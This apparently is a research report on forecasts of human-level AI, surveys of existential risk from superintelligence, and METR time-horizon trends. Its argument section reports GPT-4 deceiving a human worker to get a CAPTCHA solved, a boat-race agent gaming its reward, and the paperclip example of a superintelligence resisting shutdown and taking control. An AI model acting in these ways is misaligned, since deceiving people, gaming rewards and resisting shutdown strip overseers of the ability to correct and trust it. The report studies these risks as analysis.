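# When human-level AI is expected, and why people may fail to see superintelligence as a threat to human survival

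## What human-level AI, superintelligence and existential risk mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Many forecasters expect such a system within about two decades, and some expect AI to surpass human ability soon afterwards. A number of researchers, including people who build the leading systems, think that an AI far more capable than any human could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humans. Others think the danger is remote, or that nobody knows enough to estimate its probability. There is also a claim from psychology that people judge risks in ways that lead them to give this kind of danger too little weight.

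This report covers three questions: how soon human-level AI will come, how dangerous it would be, and how well people judge either. The answer to one does little to settle the others. For example, someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 may feel calm about it, while someone who expects it in 2080 dreads it. The answers to all three depend on what a few terms mean, and people use those terms in different senses.

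### Human-level AI

Calling an AI "human-level" requires choosing which humans to compare it with and on which tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides thinking into ten abilities that psychologists already test in people, such as reasoning and working memory, gives each a tenth of the marks, and counts a score of 100% as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Physical skill is not included. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories.

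Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *From AGI to ASI*, set the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter refers instead to most economically valuable work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this among eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything in theory, because people differ too much in ability, schooling and tools to provide a fixed standard.

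AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Katja Grace and colleagues give the wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024): HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents are to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, and to leave aside tasks where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury. This is a demanding standard. It takes in manual work as well as mental work, and the machine has to win on cost too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom first published in 2016, uses the same abbreviation for something easier: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (One expert wrote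 back that he or she could not say what a typical human is.)

Forecast dates vary widely depending on which of these they refer to. In the latest AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later. That order looks backwards, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. Sarma and colleagues, writing about a similar gap in an earlier round, say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the original occupation question, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was when such machines "could be built", which also concerns feasibility rather than deployment. Portfolio reports that the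 survey team does not know why the gap is so large.

Even when people agree on the wording, they can misunderstand one another. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. The lag for AI could be much shorter because software spreads faster than wiring. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

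Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The poll was small, and it defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. That is a considerably lower bar than the one AI Impacts uses, which is doing every task at lower cost. A researcher who says AGI exists and one who answers "2042" to AI Impacts could therefore agree about what current machines can do.

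### Superintelligence and existential risk

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Its definition varies too. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that such a system would still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), writers often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. Readers can then take a predicted date for AGI as a date for superintelligence.

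An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half covers futures in which people survive but no longer have any say in what happens. The AI Impacts survey combines both halves in one question, quoted by Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*: how likely is it that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? A researcher who answers 10% may assign most of that 10% to disempowerment, but the survey doesn't record the split.

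NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts, in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gave a 10% chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years if safeguards do not improve. The threshold for catastrophic harm was over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. One very bad cyberattack could meet that threshold, and humanity would survive it. The median answer to the AI Impacts question in the 2024 survey was also 10%, but the two figures measure very different outcomes.

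Probabilities need a deadline and a set of conditions as well as an outcome. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records three estimates of the risk of extinction:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, with no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, on the condition that no regulation or coordinated slowdown happens.

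It would be a mistake to rank these three men by pessimism from the numbers alone.

### The argument, and which steps people dispute

The case for treating superintelligence as an existential risk runs roughly as follows, and Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, states it in much this form:

1. Developers build AI that matches humans.
2. AI then goes well past the human level, perhaps quickly.
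3. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping the goals of such a system in line with human goals.
4. A system that is far more capable than people and wants something else could therefore take control away from them for good.

Few researchers reject the first step outright, and only 3.9% of those in the Cybernews poll said that AGI is impossible. The dispute is over when and how it might be achieved. In a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a sceptical commentary from the Washington think tank, relies on this figure. More than half of the Cybernews respondents also said in October 2026 that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

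The second step goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". This step is much less settled. AI that speeds up AI research accelerates progress, but the remaining problems get harder, and Genewein and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably measure at the start which effect will be stronger. The result of Tom Davidson's growth model depends largely on how fast one assumes AI can replace human researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on whether six years' worth of AI progress could happen in two years in the near future. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a top record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%.

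Brookings dismissed this step in July 2025 because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research, even at a technician's level. But by November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code that went into the company's codebase. The figure is Anthropic's own, and writing code is only part of research. It does not show that an explosion is coming, but it removes the reason Brookings gave for ruling one out.

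The third step is the alignment problem, the challenge of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. Developers usually cannot specify everything they want, so they reward a measurable substitute, and the system may learn to earn the reward without doing what they want. Brookings describes an agent trained to collect points in a computer boat race that learned to circle and pick up points without ever finishing. In another test, researchers told GPT-4 to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and it did so by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight.

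A badly chosen goal could make an AI system dangerous even if, as some object, AI systems are tools with no purposes except those people give them. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips would take resources from everything else and resist being switched off, since it could make no paper clips while off. The example requires neither malice nor consciousness, but it does require a system that pursues one goal without limit, and whether real systems would do this is an open question. The boat and CAPTCHA examples show that developers sometimes get behaviour they did not ask for, though those failures were small and people noticed them. Brookings has doubts about timing but accepts that the problem is unsolved and that building superintelligence before solving it would be extremely risky.

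The remaining step is from a misaligned system to a lasting loss of control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The word "irreversible" matters because a system that does terrible damage before people shut it down has not caused an existential catastrophe. Expert opinions on this risk vary extremely widely. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to give an estimate.

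### Splitting the probability into factors

Since the argument is a chain, its probability is a product. For a catastrophe by some year T:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(superintelligence by T, given AGI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given superintelligence by T)

The last factor includes both steps 3 and 4. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the product is 0.03, or 3%. The formula covers only this route, so the risk of people using a weaker AI to make a deadly virus would have to be added separately.

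Now suppose new evidence brings the expected date of AGI forward.

| Assumption | AGI by T | Superintelligence, given AGI | Catastrophe, given superintelligence | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| AGI likelier by T | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| ...and more years left for AI to improve before T | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| ...and less time for alignment research | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

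An earlier date raises the first factor directly and probably the second. It changes the third only under a further assumption, such as that a shorter wait leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, or that more years between superintelligence and T give more chances for something to go wrong. If the third factor stays at 0.1, the total cannot exceed 10%, whatever the timeline. An earlier expected date in a survey therefore does not by itself show that the danger has grown by the same amount.

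The general AI Impacts question on extinction has no deadline, so the date when someone expects AGI hardly affects their answer. For anyone who thinks AGI will come eventually, whether in 2030 or in 2090, the first factor, the probability that AGI arrives, is close to 1.

### What it would take to show that people underweight the risk

Polls often combine different responses to a risk: stated concern (how worried people say they are), judged probability (how likely they think it is), priority (how high they rank it against other issues), and action (what they do or pay). NDTV mentions a 2024 survey in which more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI, and another in which 83% wanted to regulate AI development or slow it down. Neither figure shows how likely respondents think such threats are. The one-sentence statement that many AI leaders signed in 2023 called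 extinction risk from AI "a global priority" without giving a probability. Brookings grants that the danger could become extreme but ranks it below more urgent harms from AI, which may be quite reasonable if the danger is far off.

To underweight a risk is to give it less probability, priority or action than the evidence, or one's own stated beliefs, would warrant. It is hard to say how much weight extinction by AI warrants, because there are no records to check estimates against, as there are for car accidents, and no closely similar class of past events from which to borrow a rate. Mandel calls this an extreme version of the reference class problem. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was not unreasonable and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading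 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives reveals little about which estimate of extinction risk is more accurate. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. These estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but they imply survival chances of 99.9% and 90%, so humanity being alive in 2100 would favour the first estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check. Agreement between experts and the public does not show that an estimate is accurate either, because both groups can make the same error.

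The remaining evidence is indirect and comes in three main kinds. One is resolved forecasts, which are predictions about AI whose date has passed, so they can be compared with what happened. If milestones keep arriving earlier than people expected, people are underestimating progress. This evidence bears mostly on the first factor in the formula, and someone who accurately predicts next year's test scores may still be a poor judge of extinction risk.

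We can identify incoherent answers without knowing the true probability. Someone who gives extinction by 2050 a higher chance than extinction by 2100 has made a mistake, and so has someone who gives "extinction or disempowerment" a lower chance than extinction alone. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which, so it can reveal careless judgement without showing that the person underestimates the risk. The HLMI and occupation dates look like a failure of this kind, but when different people answer the two questions, no individual may have contradicted themselves.

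People's actions can also fail to match their own stated views of the risk. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the industry of this when he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and go on building it. If he is right about their beliefs, the mismatch is striking. But he also described Anthropic as "locked in a race", and a developer who expects a less careful rival to build the same system anyway can think the danger enormous and still see no use in stopping alone. We can't tell whether a mismatch is underweighting without knowing what the person thought their action could change.

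## Surveys of AI researchers on when human-level AI will come

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times about when machines will match people and what would follow. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest survey, which was answered in December 2024.

Portfolio reports that the survey team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and one journal). About 10%, or 2,052 people, replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

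### How separate answers become one date

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Some respondents receive the probabilities and fill in the years, while others receive the years and fill in the probabilities. Either way, a respondent might give a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2050.

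Two steps turn these answers into a single forecast, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains. The analyst first fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability for every year, including years they never mentioned. The analyst then combines everyone's curves into one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 round, did this by averaging. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI exists by year t, and there are N respondents, the combined curve is

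F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the "50% year" is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Here is how that works with three made-up respondents:

| Chance of HLMI by | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondent A | 20% | 55% | 75% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Respondent C | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 10% | 35% | 50% |

The average reaches 50% in 2050. But A and B both gave HLMI at least an even chance by 2040, so the middle respondent's own date is 2040. The average is ten years later only because C is more sceptical. With different respondents, the average could reach 50% before the middle respondent's date. The year when the combined curve reaches 50% therefore needn't be the date a typical researcher would give.

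Adamczewski notes that both steps involve judgement. The fitting matters most for sceptics, which makes late dates less reliable than early ones. If the last date on a respondent's form is a few decades away and they give human-level AI a 5% chance by then, their answers don't determine when they would reach 50%. That date depends on the shape of the curve the analyst picked.

Respondents are also told to assume that scientific work continues without major negative disruption, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* Forecasts that allowed for a world war or a collapse in research funding would presumably give somewhat later dates.

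### The dates, and the 56-year gap

The table below compares the HLMI dates that Portfolio reports with the dates for automating every occupation. The occupation dates for 2022 and 2023 come from the journal version of the paper on the 2023 round, by Korzekwa and other members of the survey team. The 2016 date is calculated from the original paper, which put the automation of all jobs about 120 years away.

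| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The expected date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Some of the 2023 shift may come from having different respondents, because AI Impacts widened the survey that year from two publication venues to six. Even so, the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

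Three revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecast dates were too late. Good forecasters should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they would already have made it. But this is weak evidence, because three revisions are not many, each round asked a different set of people, and HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the forecasts. The revisions may also reflect shared excitement among researchers who follow the same news.

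The gap between the two columns is a bigger problem for anyone using these surveys. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, yet in 2024 the change in wording moved the date by 56 years, about three times as far as the HLMI date has moved since the series began. Researchers probably work out an answer on the spot, starting from whatever the wording brings to mind, rather than recalling a date they had already settled on.

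One guess is that "all occupations" makes people think of the last job that would be automated, perhaps a surgeon's or a judge's, and estimate when that would happen. "Every task" may instead bring to mind the short, well-defined tasks that AI is already good at. If so, the occupation answers could be too late because people focused on one job that is hard to automate, or the HLMI answers could be too early because people forgot the hard cases. The midpoint, 2070, would be no better justified than either answer.

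News reports usually give only the earlier date. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that its own headline figure did the same, describing it as "biasedly not including data" from the occupation question. Researchers' answers to one question support the claim that they expect human-level AI within about two decades, while their answers to the occupation question support a date near the end of the century.

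The direction of change survives the problem better than the dates do. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier in every round, and the occupation date has moved further, by 66 years against 17. Whatever the wording does to the level, researchers now expect both milestones sooner than their predecessors did. (Between 2016 and 2022 the occupation date moved about 28 years in the other direction, which is a warning about how noisy it is.)

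### Who answered

The response rate was 10%, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. For the 2023 round, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. This suggests that responses weren't heavily skewed towards particular groups, but it can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than less worried researchers in the same group.

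An extreme case shows how much this sort of self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees at a Harvard event on AI risk a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% among researchers in the 2023 survey. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, though the wording and answer format also differed. Self-selection is unlikely to have such a large effect in a survey that covers many other topics, but a smaller effect would be hard to detect.

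The AI Impacts team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which build the most advanced systems. The survey finds people through their publications, and Portfolio reports that these companies are publishing less and less at the relevant venues. The missing researchers probably expect faster progress. In interviews with 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reports that many researchers outside the companies regarded company leaders' predictions of imminent human-level AI as marketing spin.

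Including more company researchers would therefore probably make the dates earlier, but it is less clear whether they would be more accurate. These researchers see systems months before anyone else does, but many also own shares in the companies. Sarma and colleagues raise a selection effect that works the other way. People who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be more likely to enter the field, which would make even the existing dates too early. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

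The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared. The date of 2042 that readers saw in September 2026 reflected what researchers thought before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

The mean answer to the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 18.3% in the 2024 round, and the median was 10%. A year earlier, the 1,321 people who got this question gave a mean answer of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

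The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so it would be misleading to say that researchers now think extinction is twice as likely. Most people answer questions like this in round numbers, and few choose a number between 5% and 10%. If enough people near the middle move up from 5% to 10%, the median doubles even though opinion as a whole has shifted only modestly.

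The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. In 2024, the team pooled responses to three versions of the question from 1,489 people. Of these, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The estimates vary too widely for a single figure to represent expert opinion.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the extinction figures do not come from one oddly worded question. In 2023 the team used four versions of the question, and everyone who finished the survey had answered about outcomes like extinction in two different ways. The median was 5% for three of the versions and 10% for the other. These results agree much more closely than those for the HLMI and occupation questions.

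Two versions of the question about human extinction or disempowerment got inconsistent answers. One was about the probability that AI advances would cause such an outcome, and the other was about the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second version had the higher median, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a specific route to disaster seems to have made disaster look more likely, a well-known pattern in studies of judgement. If so, answers to the general question may be too low because people don't think of the routes, or answers to the specific question may be too high because it supplies a vivid one.

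A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other risks. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how concerning they found various scenarios over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% found the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, substantially or extremely concerning, while 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

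These answers may be consistent. A researcher could think that deepfakes are certain to do moderate harm soon and that extinction is unlikely and far off, and so worry more about deepfakes from day to day. Still, a 10% chance of losing everything is an enormous expected loss, and someone who sincerely believed in it might be expected to rank it higher than many of these researchers do. They may give the danger too little priority, or they may use "10%" loosely to mean "I can't rule it out", in which case the ranking reflects their real view better than the number does. When asked about research funding, 72% wanted more work on AI safety, which fits either explanation.

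### A mathematics forecast that already looks wrong

Most of the 2024 survey's long-range questions will stay open for years, but one may already have been settled. It asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famously hard questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median estimate as about 2054.

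In September 2026, less than two years after the researchers answered, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This Millennium problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. If the proof is right, the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts from the same model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

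Todd writes that nobody has formally validated the result yet and that doing so could take several years. Many of the other manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof passes the computer's check, a mathematician must confirm that the code states the problem people wanted solved. Because OpenAI has not released the model, outsiders can check its results but can't run it to see how often it fails or how much help it had.

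The forecast may have failed even if the Navier–Stokes proof turns out to contain a mistake. The survey used the Millennium problems as an example of major unsolved problems, so some of the other results from October may be important enough to count. Mathematicians will have to judge which of those results solved hard, long-standing problems and which solved problems that were open only because few people had tried them.

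A median of 2054 puts half the probability on earlier years, including some on 2026. Without the full distribution, we can't tell whether researchers gave a solution by now a 10% chance or a 1% chance. Todd also chose this example after the event from a survey that covers many milestones, and the biggest miss is the one most likely to be noticed. But many others made the same mistake. Todd himself had given a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

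*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier forecast than the 2024 respondents gave. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because helping is a lower bar than solving and the panel answered after further fast progress in AI. Both still put the likely date well after 2026.

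The mathematics date also seems late given the HLMI date from the same survey. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better than human workers by 2042, but expected AI to take another 12 years to solve a Millennium problem. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because human mathematicians have solved only one of the seven problems, and a machine could be better than all of them and still be unable to solve the rest. But anyone who pictured large numbers of tireless machines outdoing every living mathematician at lower cost would probably not expect them to need over a decade to solve one.

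The forecasting error does not show that HLMI is also 28 years closer than researchers think. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and a system that proves theorems may be unable to fix a sink. The error suggests that experts judge how hard a task is for a machine partly by how hard it is for people. Mathematics at this level is among the hardest thinking people do, but it has clear rules and a computer can often check the answer, so it suits current training methods well. Errors of this kind could make researchers' forecasts too late for some tasks and too early for others.

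### Why researchers disagree, and what they want done

A 2025 survey of AI experts examined why opinions on existential risk vary so widely. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the participants, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The participants who were least familiar with concepts like this were also the least concerned.

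Some experts may underweight the danger because they haven't studied it, and the survey recommends that people who want to communicate AI safety begin with the basic concepts. But the link between knowledge and concern could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Knowing a concept also doesn't make it correct. People who can explain what a rising sign is, for example, are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could, by teaching the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers and then comparing the two halves' estimates.

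Researchers are just as divided about how fast AI should be developed. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 34% said that a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that in an earlier University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible. About half of the respondents thought that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI.

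In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey is almost certainly the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October. According to Playtech, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow frontier development and 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily, a total of 54.9%, while about a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. "Stopping" therefore refers to a temporary pause.

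With 103 respondents, chance alone could easily move that total by almost ten percentage points in either direction, so the poll can't establish that a majority of AI researchers hold this view. The rise from 34% to 55% also doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because the two surveys put different questions to different groups. Cybernews asked what should happen, while AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic. Opinion may well have moved, since the Cybernews respondents answered in the weeks after Coxon's public resignation and during a heated debate about safety, but repeating the AI Impacts question would give much better evidence of a change.

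The same poll also shows that support for slowing down does not depend on fear of a rogue machine. When asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose deliberate misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and only 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. In addition, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Still, nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

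## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

Some forecasters measure how fast AI systems are improving and extrapolate the trend, rather than asking researchers for a date. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. Predictions that AI will soon do a month's work on its own usually come from extrapolating this trend.

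### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Time people on the tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, which ranged from picking out a particular type of file from four names (three seconds) to making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster (eight hours) and beyond. METR recorded more than 2,500 hours of attempts by professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who succeeded.
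2. Run the AI model about eight times on each task, and mark each run as a success or a failure. The model works inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR uses the same scaffold for most models, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. Read off the length at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times in five.

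The curve has the form

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. The same curve gives it about a 94% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 36% on a 20-hour task and 20% on a 50-hour task.

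A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. The model may finish them much sooner, and it may fail at other tasks that take a person less than ten hours.

### From two seconds to 16 hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
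| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) adopted in January 2026. METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% to correct a modelling error.

The exact values depend heavily on the tasks. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set. Changing the tasks increased the same model's horizon by more than half.

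The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data to allow for how much people vary. If METR hired people who were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out human attempts that failed, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

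Even people who know the data well have underestimated how fast the horizon is growing. When Opus 4.5 was the best model METR had measured, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that its horizon of about 12 hours already accounted for more than half of the doublings she had predicted for the whole year.

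### Seven months, four months or 89 days

Forecasters use three different doubling times, and the choice affects a forecast more than any model's exact horizon does. The table shows how long it would take, at each doubling time, to get from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Growth in a year | From 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
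| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 7 months | models since 2019 | 3.3 times | 27 months | May 2028 |
| about 4 months | models since 2023, and forecasters' estimates of the current rate | 8 times | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 89 days | models since 2024 | 17 times | 11 months | January 2027 |

The number of doublings is log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, that adds or removes only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. Switching from the four-month rate to the seven-month rate delays the date by a year.

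The seven-month doubling time is based on the most data. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, and predicted that the horizon would reach one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Using newer tasks, METR estimated 196 days over the same long period, but it reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

Using only models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland at 4.5 months. The 89-day figure uses only models released since 2024, so it is the most current but is based on the fewest models.

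Part of the speed-up may come from how the test works. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so its immediate successors could extend it with relatively little improvement.

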